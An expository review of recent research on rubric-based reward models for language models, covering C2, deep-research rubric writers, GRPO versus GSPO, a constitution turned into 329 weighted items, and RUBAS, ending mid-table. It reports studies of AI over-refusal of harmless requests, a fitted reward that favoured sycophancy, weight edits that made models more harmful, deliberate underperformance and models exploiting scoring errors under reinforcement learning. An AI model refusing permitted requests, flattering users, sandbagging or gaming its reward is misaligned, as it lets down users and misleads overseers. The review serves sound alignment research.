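Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM have no mechanism for rejecting a bad rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured how much a bad rubric can reduce a judge's accuracy. They had Qwen3-8B write five rubrics for each of a set of difficult RM-Bench pairs, had GPT-5 grade the rubrics, and kept 300 pairs with at least one good and one bad rubric. A judge trained without rubrics chose correctly 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 62.4% with a random one, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. Some of this spread comes from the grading method, because GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the other. Still, bad rubrics clearly reduced accuracy, and random ones barely helped.

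C2 learns from preference pairs alone, without rubrics from people or a larger model. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics and then judges the pair with each of them. The measure of a rubric is its margin, the log-probability that the judge gives to the preferred answer minus the log-probability it gives to the other. In this invented example, the judge already leans the right way without a rubric:

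| Rubric | Probability of choosing the preferred answer | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.41 | – |
| A | 0.90 | 2.20 | helpful |
| B | 0.55 | 0.20 | neither |
| C | 0.20 | −1.39 | misleading |

A helpful rubric must lead the judge to the right choice with a larger margin than the judge had alone, and a misleading rubric must lead it to the wrong choice with a lower margin than it had alone. C2 keeps the most extreme rubric of each kind.

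DPO then trains the writer to favour rubrics like A over rubrics like C. GRPO trains the judge to label each rubric helpful or misleading before giving a verdict. The reward weights are 0.6 for the correct verdict, 0.3 for the correct label and 0.1 for the format. When the trained judge labels a rubric misleading, it decides again without the rubric.

Kawabata and Sugawara trained two models of about eight billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The averages below cover four benchmarks.

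| Judge | Tulu3-8B, RM-Bench | Tulu3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench | Qwen3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.1 | 45.3 | 80.1 | 75.0 |
| Trained without rubrics | 64.9 | 55.0 | 81.3 | 74.7 |
| Same, with the base model's rubrics | 64.2 | 52.8 | 81.3 | 75.6 |
| Same, with Qwen3-32B's rubrics | 77.7 | 70.4 | 84.6 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 65.6 | 58.3 | 87.8 | 78.5 |

The headline gain of 6.5 points on RM-Bench is for Qwen3-8B, while Tulu3-8B gained 0.7 points. Qwen3-8B also matched the average it reached with rubrics from a model four times its size, but Tulu3-8B fell 12 points short. The results are averages of three training runs that differed little, so they are more reliable than results from single runs.

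The judge's ability to reject rubrics contributes more to the gain than better rubric writing does. For Qwen3-8B, replacing the critical judge with the ordinary one lowered the average score over three benchmarks by 2.3 points, while replacing the trained writer with the base model lowered it by 1.5. In another test, Kawabata and Sugawara raised the share of bad rubrics from 10% to 90%. The ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, and C2's fell from 76% to 70%. As a critical judge, the weaker Tulu3-8B sometimes rejected good rubrics, and it did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when most rubrics were good.

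With Qwen3-8B, C2 generates about 2,500 tokens and takes 4.8 seconds per comparison, compared with 1,000 tokens and 2.0 seconds for the judge without rubrics. C2 still scores about two points higher when that judge uses the same number of tokens for majority voting.

The biggest drawback may be that C2's rubric writer sees both answers. It writes a new rubric for every pair, so developers can't store one per prompt, and comparing all pairs among 16 answers would take 120 rubrics. The writer could also decide which answer it prefers and then write a question that only that answer passes. Such a rubric might raise accuracy, but it would be closer to a justification of the verdict than a standard set beforehand.

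### Auditing by sample

None of the three papers compares its rubrics with a single general rubric applied by the same judge, so the benefit of writing a rubric for each prompt is hard to measure. Gunjal and colleagues found that a generic list worked less well than rubrics for each prompt. But Auto-Rubric's single rubric raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench2 by 6.5 points, while C2 raised it by 1.3 over the untrained model. The set-ups differ too much to show which approach is better (Auto-Rubric used ten votes, and C2 left out one part of the benchmark). The case for a rubric per prompt is strongest where prompts contain explicit demands.

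Some oversight is lost because people can read only a sample of the rubrics. At a minute each, reading the rubrics for 35,700 prompts would take about 600 hours, and a model in use keeps writing more. Kawabata and Sugawara read 80 rubrics from the base Qwen3-8B and 80 from C2's rubric writer, without knowing which model had written which. They found no errors in 35.0% of the base model's rubrics and 52.5% of C2's. Only 5% of C2's rubrics were vague, compared with 34% of the base model's, but 19% of C2's demanded more than the prompt did, compared with 13% of the base model's.

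A sample of 80 rubrics is enough to find common faults like these, though the margin of error on the 52.5% is about 11 points either way. It would probably miss rare ones. If one rubric in 1,000 contained a dangerous criterion, there would be about 36 such rubrics among 35,700, but a sample of 80 would have only an 8% chance of including one. A reviewer would need to read about 3,000 rubrics to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

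Correcting a fault is also harder than with ARGO, where deleting a line from the rubric changes how the judge scores a whole domain. Here each rubric applies to one prompt, so deleting a line fixes only that prompt. To remove the fault everywhere, developers would have to change the rubric-writing model's instructions or retrain the model, then read another sample of rubrics to see whether the change worked.

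The split into hard rules and principles could make some of this checking easier. A reviewer can compare a hard rule directly with the prompt, and code could verify the simplest ones, such as paragraph limits. In one example from Xu and colleagues, Rubric-RM's judge counted three paragraphs in an answer that had two. The principles in the printed examples are mostly stock phrases about clarity, logic and balance. Rubric-ARM's rubric for whether a thumb war is violent even includes a "respectful and empathetic tone". A reviewer could group thousands of such phrases into a short list, which would show what the rubric writer usually includes but not which prompts received an unusual criterion.

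## Rubrics for research reports: GRPO and GSPO compared

Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM write rubrics for fairly short answers. A deep-research agent searches the web over many rounds and then writes a long report, which is harder to score because two good reports can differ in coverage, depth and organisation at once. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used experts' choices between pairs of reports to train a model that writes a rubric for each research request. They trained it with GRPO and with GSPO, and GRPO performed better, though probably not for the reason they give.

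### Choosing between two good reports

Lv and colleagues generated questions from a network of linked facts and had GPT-5 rewrite them as requests for reports. For example, a trivia question about the eye colour of the cat breed that inspired the Cheshire Cat became a request for a study of the likely breed, its coats and its eyes. Language models wrote several reports per request, and a filter kept only the best two, so choosing between them is hard, unlike in the HealthBench pairs of Gunjal and colleagues, where one answer was deliberately worse.

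Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared pairs of reports. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. The guidelines suggested 10–15 minutes per comparison, so 5,651 pairs would take around 3,500 hours of expert time. The experts also recorded the main reason for each choice, but Lv and colleagues used these reasons only for quality control.

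Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Lv and colleagues treat this figure as a practical upper limit on a rubric's accuracy. But they test the rubrics against the majority vote, which is less noisy than one person's choice. If every pair were equally difficult, 71.4% agreement would mean that each expert picks the generally favoured report 83% of the time. A majority of three experts would then pick it 92% of the time, so a perfect rubric would score 92%. The limit is as low as 71.4% only if every pair is either obvious to everyone or a toss-up. The real limit is probably between the two, which leaves more room for improvement than the paper suggests.

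### The three parts of the reward

The rubric writer, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sees only the request and writes eight rubrics for it. Each criterion has a title, a one-sentence description and a weight from 1 to 5, or −1 or −2 if it describes an error. A much larger judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rates both reports from 1 to 10 on every criterion. The training code rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1 and takes their weighted average. The reward for a rubric is the sum of three parts:

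| Part | How it is decided | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Does the preferred report score strictly higher? | +1 if so, otherwise −1 |
| Quality | A judge reads the request and the rubric, without the reports, and rates coverage, logic and relevance | 0 to 4 |
| Format | Can the code read the rubric? | 0 if so, otherwise −1 |

One printed rubric, for a report on common network failures, has 13 criteria. Covering several kinds of failure has a weight of 5, giving troubleshooting steps has 4, and "Technical Errors" has −2. The judge is instructed to rate only how well the report matches each description, not whether a match is good or bad. A report full of mistakes therefore gets a high rating on the last criterion, and the negative weight turns it into a deduction. This avoids the confusion over signs in the medical rubric of Gunjal and colleagues.

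The rubrics average 13.3 criteria, and about a fifth of these are penalties. The prompt accounts for much of this, because it specifies 7 to 20 criteria and defines the penalties, including their weights. Lv and colleagues nevertheless say that the number of criteria settled at this level without explicit constraints and that the model learned to include penalties without explicit supervision.

Applying the rubrics takes a lot of compute. With 32 requests per training step, eight rubrics per request and two reports to rate, one step takes about 6,800 judge calls, each of which includes an entire report. Lv and colleagues trained the rubric writer on eight GPUs and ran the judge on 192.

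### Accuracy and paired Cohen's d

Preference accuracy on held-out pairs measures only how often the preferred report scores higher, so Lv and colleagues also report paired Cohen's d, the mean score difference (preferred minus rejected) divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences on four pairs are 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 and −0.06, the accuracy is 75%, the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.059, so d is 0.51. Doubling every difference leaves d unchanged, so it measures how consistently a rubric separates the reports, not how far apart it scores them.

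| Method | Accuracy | d |
|---|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.78% | 0.192 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B scores each report without a rubric | 54.01% | 0.246 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B writes the rubric | 58.54% | 0.314 |
| Same model after imitating GPT-5's rubrics | 59.58% | 0.317 |
| GPT-5 writes the rubric | 60.80% | 0.328 |
| GRPO, quality reward | 61.50% | 0.296 |
| GRPO, preference reward | 64.81% | 0.384 |
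| GRPO, all three parts | 65.68% | 0.376 |

The general rubric has a positive d but an accuracy below 50%. It may often have given both reports the same score, which counts as an error. Or a few large differences in the right direction may have outweighed many small ones in the wrong direction.

Most of the improvement comes from the preference reward. Nearly all the published percentages are consistent with a test set of 574 pairs, which would mean the full reward gets only five more pairs right than the preference reward alone. A rubric may also add little when the judge is strong. GPT-5 scored 60.28% when it rated the reports directly, almost the same as with its own rubrics.

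### Training agents with the learned rubrics

Lv and colleagues then used the rubrics and GRPO to train Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open model built for web research. They tested it on the 100 requests of DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini-2.5-Pro grades the reports for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. The agent used the same workflow in every row below, updating its notes, plan and draft report as it read.

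| Rubrics used in training | Accuracy on preference pairs | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.8 |
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| Imitation of GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| GPT-5's rubrics | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| GRPO-trained rubric writer | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The last score is just below the 49.7 of Google's Gemini DeepResearch on the official leaderboard. Oddly, moving from the general rubric to GPT-5's raised preference accuracy by twelve points and the report score by 0.5, while the next five points of accuracy came with a gain of 5.9. Accuracy may matter more above some threshold, or reinforcement learning may have changed the rubrics in a way that suits Gemini's grading. Repeated training runs would help to rule out luck. Lv and colleagues also didn't ask their experts to compare reports from the differently trained agents, which would have been the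 most direct test of whether people like the result.

### Why GRPO did better than GSPO

Zheng and colleagues recommend GSPO for mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, so Lv and colleagues tried both GRPO and GSPO with otherwise identical settings. The two methods reached nearly the same reward in training, but GSPO's rubrics had consistently higher entropy.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at each token. Two possible continuations with probabilities of 0.50 each give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.20. A rubric writer with higher entropy produces more varied rubrics for the same request. Lv and colleagues wanted stable, consistent rubrics, so they chose GRPO. On the test pairs, GSPO's rubrics also had lower accuracy than GRPO's (62.02% vs. 65.68%) and a lower d (0.337 vs. 0.376).

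The nearly equal training rewards are compatible with this gap in accuracy. The preference part of the reward is +1 or −1, so a 3.66-percentage-point difference in accuracy changes the average reward by about 0.07. That would be hard to see on a curve that also includes a quality rating from 0 to 4.

Lv and colleagues think that GRPO's per-token ratios keep rubrics closer to the required format, while GSPO's single ratio is less sensitive to individual tokens, so the model can keep producing differently worded rubrics that earn similar rewards. They did not test this explanation. They could, for instance, have counted the malformed rubrics under each method or varied the clipping range.

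The settings Lv and colleagues list suggest that GRPO and GSPO would make the same updates in their training. Zheng and colleagues show that the two methods' gradients differ only in the ratios that multiply each token's contribution. If training makes only one update per batch, every ratio is 1, nothing is clipped, and the two methods make the same update, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also points out. Lv and colleagues list 32 requests per batch with eight rubrics each, or 256 rubrics, and an update size of 256, which means one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues made four updates per batch.

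The ratios could still have differed from 1 because separate programs generate the rubrics and train the model, and the same token may pass through different sub-networks in each. If the training code compared probabilities across the two programs, GRPO and GSPO would have behaved differently. But both runs apparently used a clipping range of 0.2, which is so wide for GSPO that it would have clipped almost nothing. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* suggests that GSPO's benefit comes from clipping. If so, the experiment tested GSPO without its most useful part.

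The accuracy gap could also be due to chance. It is 21 pairs out of 574, from one training run per method. If the two sets of rubrics led to different verdicts on a quarter of the pairs, a gap at least this large would occur by chance nearly 10% of the time, even without counting variation between training runs.

So the comparison is a weak reason to prefer GRPO for rubric writers in general. There is no good evidence for preferring GSPO either. In *ARCANE* (2025), Masters and colleagues used GSPO but reported no GRPO run. Their manager, Qwen3-8B, isn't a mixture-of-experts model, so the strongest practical argument for GSPO didn't apply.

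### Different weights, same preference

Whichever optimiser trains the rubric writer, a reward based on one choice between two reports can't determine 13 weights. Two criteria are enough to show why:

| Report | Accuracy | Clarity | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

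If the experts preferred A to B, both sets of weights earn a preference reward of +1, and so does any other set that gives accuracy more than 0.4 of the total. The two sets rank B and C differently, so an expert's choice between B and C would narrow the range, but Lv and colleagues' data contain only one pair per request. Because the rubric writer learns from thousands of other requests, it would lose rewards elsewhere if it generally overweighted clarity, but the weights for any particular request remain loosely constrained.

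The difference in weights matters when the rubric is used as a reward for writing reports. Raising clarity by 0.1 increases the reward by 0.02 under the first set of weights and by 0.05 under the second, so the second set gives an agent more than twice the incentive to improve clarity.

In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to constrain the weights directly. Their system, CARE, writes a new rubric at each turn of an emotional-support conversation. It divides the weight among understanding the user's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them to act. The preference reward is the weighted average of the preferred reply's margins in these three areas. Huang and colleagues point out that this reward doesn't make the weights reflect the kinds of support in the preferred reply.

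The reward is highest when all the weight is on the area where the two replies differ most, which may not be the area that matters most to the user. For example, if the margins are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, equal weights give a reward of 0.33, while putting all the weight on the first area gives 0.6.

CARE therefore adds a reward for the order of the weights. A model labels the support strategies in the preferred reply, such as reassurance or advice, and counts how many belong to each area. The area with the most strategies should have the highest weight, and an area with none shouldn't outweigh one that has some. Each violation removes half of this reward. Only the order matters, so weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 get the same reward as 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Counting strategies is also crude, because people might have preferred a reply for its one piece of advice even though it also contained three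 reassurances.

With the additional reward, the preferred reply scored higher in 59.4% of 166 held-out pairs, compared with 56.4% without it, a difference of five pairs. The evidence that weights matter in later training is stronger. On SentientBench, a test with simulated users, a model trained with CARE's rubrics scored 91.4, and one trained with the same criteria but equal weights scored 64.2. Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit from their category labels, but those were fixed for each prompt, while CARE's weights change during a conversation. Equal weights are only one alternative, so a closer test of the problem would compare several sets of weights that rank the preference pairs equally well.

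The experts' written reasons could help check rubrics for research reports. If an expert chose a report because it covered two more of the requested questions, a rubric that puts most of its weight on tone is probably wrong, even if it picks the same report.

### Telling answers apart and describing the task

A rubric writer trained with a preference reward can omit important criteria as well as misjudge their weights. Suppose a user asks for a report in Spanish and both reports are in Spanish. A criterion that requires Spanish doesn't distinguish between them, so the rubric writer earns no preference reward for including it. The criterion is still needed in training, because without it an agent isn't penalized for switching to English.

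Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, measured the size of this problem. They trained a small rubric writer to imitate rubrics that a larger model had written from the prompt alone. A judge then scores each answer separately and can run Python code for anything countable. In one example, the prompt requires the letter p at least 15 times. The judge's code counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, while Rubric-ARM's judge, which can only read the answers, chose the wrong one every time. The judge scores hard rules as 0 or 1 and principles from 0 to 100. Principles affect the ranking only when two answers satisfy the same number of hard rules.

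Liu and Wang then trained the rubric writer further with GRPO. The reward was 1 if the preferred answer scored strictly higher under the rubric, and 0 otherwise. They compared the rubrics generated before and after this step with rubrics that experts had written from the prompts in RubricBench. They call how closely the generated rubrics match the experts' "rubric fidelity", which is different from faithfulness to preferences. They measured it with F1, which combines the share of generated criteria that match an expert's with the share of the expert's criteria that the generated rubric covers.

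| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, average of 11 tests | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| F1 against expert rubrics, chat | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| F1 against expert rubrics, instruction following | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Hard rules as a share of criteria, chat | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Hard rules as a share of criteria, instruction following | 66.1% | 52.5% |

The rubrics became slightly better at telling answers apart but clearly worse at listing what the task required. On instruction-following prompts, many of the expert criteria they stopped covering were explicit demands, such as writing entirely in Spanish or in capital letters. The rubrics listed general qualities such as accuracy instead.

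Ties explain much of the change. Two answers often tie because they satisfy the same hard rules, and a tie earns no reward. A graded principle nearly always breaks the tie, and even a random guess earns 0.5 on average. On the instruction-following pairs, ties fell from 4.1% to 1.4%. But the trained rubrics were correct only 46.5% of the time when principles decided the result, compared with 77.1% when hard rules did. The reward used by Lv and colleagues also favors guessing over ties, since a tie earns −1 and a guess averages 0.

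Some of the fall in F1 may come from the model that matches the criteria. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts wanted a clear step-by-step structure. The matcher accepted a criterion from before GRPO about an organised, easy-to-follow answer, but rejected one from after it about an answer "sufficiently clear and organized to be followed". However, the shift from hard rules to principles doesn't depend on the matcher.

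It is also unclear how much harm the lower fidelity does. Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both versions of the rubric writer. The earlier version gave a higher average with DPO (57.9 vs. 57.4), while the later version gave a higher average with GRPO (57.4 vs. 56.6). Each result comes from a single training run, so neither difference means much.

The quality reward of Lv and colleagues might protect criteria that a preference reward neglects, because it depends on how well a rubric covers the request rather than on how two reports differ. We can't tell from their accuracy figures whether it does, since a requirement that both reports meet doesn't affect which one ranks higher. To find out, they would have to compare the rubrics with ones that experts wrote from the same requests.

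## A constitution as 329 scored items with fitted weights

One choice between two reports can't determine 13 weights. Weights are easier to fit when every prompt shares the same criteria, because each comparison adds evidence about the same weights. Gaebler and colleagues took this approach with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. They turned it into 329 separately scored items, fitted weights for 89 of them, and edited some of those weights to change how trained models behave.

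### Earlier rewards with fitted weights

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factuality and readability, and added the answer's length as a fourteenth. They used logistic regression on the differences between two answers' feature scores to find the weights that best predicted which answer people preferred. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a weighted sum of readable features in place of a network's score. To limit overfitting, they added a regulariser, which penalises large weights. They chose its form and strength by five-fold cross-validation, fitting the weights on four fifths of the training data, testing them on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth had served as the test.

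Go and colleagues tested this reward on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, using the small open model Flan-T5-XL to rate the features. They used the reward to pick the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2 preferred that answer to a randomly chosen one 74% of the time, compared with 59% for an ordinary reward model built on the same network. A single helpfulness rating already gave 71%, so most of the gain came from asking a language model for a rating, and little from dividing the question into 14 parts.

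At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fitted weights for a narrower purpose, which was to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse. A grader model estimates the probability that simple statements are true of an answer, for example that it contains an apology or judgmental language. The rule-based reward is a weighted sum of 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy. Training adds this sum to the score from a reward model that considers only helpfulness. For each pair in which answer A should outrank answer B, the weights are fitted to reduce a hinge loss on the total reward R:

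max(0, 1 + R(B) − R(A))

The loss is zero only when A leads by at least 1 point. If the helpfulness model gives a short, polite refusal 1.0 and a sermon 1.4, the loss starts at 1.4 and falls as the rules raise the refusal's score relative to the sermon's. A written policy sets the correct order, not people's choices. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

In a blind evaluation by members of the research team, a model trained with human safety data gave no unsafe answers but refused 15% of harmless requests. The model trained with rules gave unsafe answers 2.7% of the time and refused 3% of harmless requests. Mu and colleagues consider the rule-trained model better balanced, though a developer who cares mostly about avoiding unsafe answers might disagree.

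### Turning the constitution into items

Both systems used at most 23 features at a time. To cover a whole constitution, Gaebler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 divide the document into sections and draft items for each. Each item has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale with every level described, and notes for the grader. One item measures whether the model wavers when a user argues cleverly for crossing one of the constitution's absolute limits. An answer gets 0 if the model holds firm or the user made no such argument, 1 if the model partly concedes, and 2 if it crosses the limit or comes close.

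They revised the items over several passes to meet four requirements:

- Coverage: the items should include a broad range of behaviours that matter for the reward, because changing one weight may otherwise shift behaviours that no item measures.
- Coherence: each item should describe one behaviour. For example, they split an item on political balance into one for liberal arguments and one for conservative arguments, which distinguishes an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither.
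- Monotonicity: a higher score should always mean more of the behaviour.
- Judgeability: a grader should be able to score the item from the information available, including when the behaviour isn't relevant.

Monotonicity matters because a weighted sum can only push each item's score in one direction. If one scale ran from soft to harsh feedback, any weight on it would favour one extreme. Separate items for "too soft" and "too harsh", both with negative weights, can favour something in between. They excluded deliberate underperformance because it fails the judgeability criterion, since nobody can establish from one answer that a model could have done better.

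GPT-5.4-mini scored the same answers repeatedly to reveal unclear wording, and other models then rewrote the items with inconsistent scores. The final rubric has 329 items in 50 subsections. About 60% of the items concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

Only 89 items were active in the experiments. Gaebler and colleagues kept an item if its scores varied enough (an entropy of at least 0.47 bits) in at least one of their four test settings. A yes-or-no item reaches this level if it applies to 10% of answers. They also kept every item they planned to use for steering.

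Dropping low-entropy items saves a lot of grading, and an item that gives every candidate the same score can't affect which candidate wins. But whether an item passes the threshold depends on how often the behaviour occurs, not on how serious it is. A behaviour found in one answer in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so its item would be dropped even if the behaviour were catastrophic. The fitted reward therefore covers only the part of the constitution that varied enough in these experiments, and a developer would need different prompts to fit weights for the rest.

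### Scoring by counterfactual conversation

A grader can't reliably detect sycophancy by reading one answer, because praise for a poem may be deserved. For three of the 89 items, Gaebler and colleagues therefore compared the answer with what the model would have written under less pressure:

1. The grader rewrites the conversation without the user's opinion, or without details such as names and pronouns that reveal who somebody is. Everything relevant to the task stays in.
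2. A fresh copy of the model answers the rewritten conversation.
3. The grader compares the substance of the two answers and scores the difference from 0 to 4, ignoring tone, length and wording.

Suppose a model rates a mathematical solution 5 out of 5, but rates the same solution 3 when the user says they dislike it. This counts as sycophancy because the rating moved in the direction the user wanted. A move in the other direction would count under a second item, performative independence, which covers disagreeing with users for show. The third item measures discrimination by how much the answer changes when demographic details are removed.

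Some differences between answers are due to chance, because a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. The grader is instructed not to guess which differences these are, on the grounds that chance will average out over many comparisons. That is reasonable for fitting a weight, but less so for choosing the best answer to one prompt, where a single lucky score can decide the result.

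### Fitting weights to rankings

The reward for answer y to prompt x is a weighted sum of its scores:

r(x, y) = Σ βⱼφⱼ(x, y)

where φⱼ is the score on item j and βⱼ is its weight. To fit the weights, Gaebler and colleagues used rankings by the same three models they planned to train: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model read the whole constitution, chose the best of several answers to a prompt, then the best of the remainder, and so on. The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of such a ranking. At every step, the chance of choosing an answer is

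exp(r) / (sum of exp(r) over the answers still available)

If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best answer ranks first with probability 0.67 and the second-best then beats the worst with probability 0.73, so the order from best to worst has probability 0.49. With only two answers, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. The fitted weights are those that make the recorded rankings most probable.

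Gaebler and colleagues describe plain maximum likelihood and mention no regulariser. Go and colleagues do mention one, though they had far fewer weights to fit. Each model supplied 800 rankings covering about 4,000 answers, which gives around 3,200 choices, or 36 per weight, and many items probably vary in only one or two of the four settings. If an item scored above zero only in answers that came last, maximum likelihood would make its weight more negative without limit. A penalty on large weights would prevent this, and cross-validation could set its strength.

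When the rankings come from Gemma, the weights describe how Gemma applies the constitution, which may differ from what Anthropic intended or what people prefer. Gemma also produced the item scores, so one misinterpretation could affect both the scores and the rankings and make the fit look better than it is.

### Agreement with neural reward models

Gaebler and colleagues compared the rubrics' rankings with those of five neural reward models. On harmful requests, the rubrics fitted with Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as well as the neural models agreed with one another. The GPT-OSS rubric agreed much less, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). Agreement was also lower in the other three settings, which were political questions, feedback on users' texts and job recommendations.

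Low agreement with neural reward models is hard to interpret. The rubric may be better than those models, which can reward sycophancy, as Gaebler and colleagues point out. It may also be worse, because GPT-OSS could have scored the items badly or ranked the answers oddly. Comparing GPT-OSS's own rankings with those of the neural models would help distinguish these explanations.

The paper doesn't report a more basic test of how often the fitted weights reproduce rankings not used to fit them, so their faithfulness to the rankings is unknown. Their faithfulness to people's preferences is also unknown, because no people ranked the answers.

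### Changing behaviour by editing weights

To steer a model, Gaebler and colleagues changed a few weights, used the new reward to pick the best candidate answer to each training prompt, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. Scoring requires many item grades (about 2.35 million for Gemma's answers), but it happens only once because the scores can be reused with new weights.

For political lean, they used 2,000 questions on 25 topics and prepared candidates that argued each side with different strength. The edited reward is

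r′ = r + (β_lean / 2) × σ × (conservative score − liberal score)

where σ is the standard deviation of the original reward over the candidates. With β_lean set to 1, an answer that scores two points higher for conservative argument than for liberal argument gains one standard deviation. A negative β_lean favours liberal answers.

All three models moved in the intended direction as β_lean changed, according to a separate judge, gpt-5.6-luna. They also moved on seven topics not used in training, including abortion, guns and climate. Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the range found among existing commercial and open models.

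Fine-tuning a model on conservative answers predictably makes it more conservative. The results for intermediate settings are more useful, because a developer can choose a point on the scale without collecting new preferences. The experiments don't show how much the full rubric contributes to this control, because the paper doesn't compare it with a simpler method in which one judge rates the political lean of each candidate answer and the model is fine-tuned on answers with the desired lean.

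In the second experiment, which used harmful requests, Gaebler and colleagues raised the weights on four items, among them "treating the user as an intelligent adult" and "engagement with the user's final goals", and left the items about harm unchanged. The models became more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of harm absent from training. The researchers had selected prompts where the more helpful of two existing answers was also the less safe one. This selection ensured some conflict between helpfulness and safety, so the same change might do little harm on ordinary requests.

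The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weights made some models more liberal, especially a Gemma model steered strongly towards conservative answers. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed fairly stable. On IFEval, Qwen and GPT-OSS generally scored lower than their untrained versions, while Gemma scored higher. Each setting had only one training run, and the confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between runs.

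All of these experiments selected answers from a fixed set of candidates, four to nine per prompt in most settings, and then fine-tuned the model. The reward could therefore affect only which existing answers were selected. Under reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own new outputs, the model could learn to produce unusual answers that exploit mistakes in the scoring. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether their edits would still work as intended in that case.

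### Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so answers that shifted towards the user's opinion scored higher, other things being equal. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

Gaebler and colleagues countered this incentive by subtracting a penalty for both sycophancy and performative independence. Penalising only sycophancy might have taught the model to contradict users. They tested the result with poems and mathematical solutions, each presented once by a user who liked the text and once by a user who disliked it. The difference between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, and also shrank for written arguments, which were absent from training.

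Some of the difference remained even at the strongest penalty, partly because of scoring error. The selection step takes the candidate with the lowest sycophancy score, which may be a sycophantic answer that the grader scored too leniently. A larger penalty can't fix this because it only makes the selection depend more on the faulty score. Averaging several scores for each answer would help, but it requires more scoring.

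Developers could also prevent such faults with sign constraints. Gaebler and colleagues fitted a second version of the reward in which no desirable behaviour could have a negative weight and no undesirable behaviour could have a positive one. They left the two political items unconstrained because neither direction is right. Steering results and agreement with neural reward models were similar to those of the first version.

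In a case like Gemma's, the constraint would typically set the sycophancy weight to zero. That removes the incentive but adds no penalty, so a developer who wants to discourage sycophancy would still have to choose a negative weight by hand. Sign constraints also require someone to decide in advance which behaviours are desirable, which is easy for sycophancy but harder for behaviours such as giving unrequested advice.

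### Injected gender bias

Sign constraints can correct a bias only if it has its own item. To study a bias that doesn't, Gaebler and colleagues used a task in which a model recommends a job in one of two occupations. Women hold at least 90% of the positions in one and at most 10% in the other. The candidate descriptions differed only in names and pronouns. The researchers then corrupted the preference labels by reversing them with probability q whenever the preferred recommendation went against the gender stereotype.

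As q rose from 0 to 1, models trained with neural rewards made stereotypical recommendations much more often. They also became more stereotypical when choosing films for men and women, a task the training had not covered. Models trained with the rubric, with or without sign constraints, changed little in either task.

The rubric resists this bias because no item records who benefits. The discrimination item gives the same score whether a response uses a woman's name to steer her towards nursing or away from it, so no weight on that item can favour the stereotype. The bias could still enter through other items if they correlate with stereotypical answers.

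The comparison is somewhat unfair to the neural models. They learned from 400 hiring pairs, all subject to the corruption, while the rubric's weights came from 200 such pairs and 600 unaltered rankings on other subjects. The unaltered rankings may have limited how much the corruption changed the weights. Fitting the rubric to the hiring pairs alone would show how much of the protection comes from the choice of items.

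Limiting the reward to its items protects it from learning biases outside them, but also prevents it from learning legitimate preferences outside them. If people valued humour and no item covered it, the rubric would not reflect their choices about humour, just as it did not reflect the stereotypes.

### Fixed and generated weights in RUBAS

It is also worth asking how precise the weights need to be. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained agents to use tools safely, with a reward that combines four dimensions: choice of tools, inputs to the tools, the final response and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 writes the criteria for each task, and code checks nearly all of them. The researchers compared weights that a model generated for each task with weights they had set by hand:

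| Dimension | Harmless tasks | Sensitive tasks | Harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tools | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Tool inputs | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
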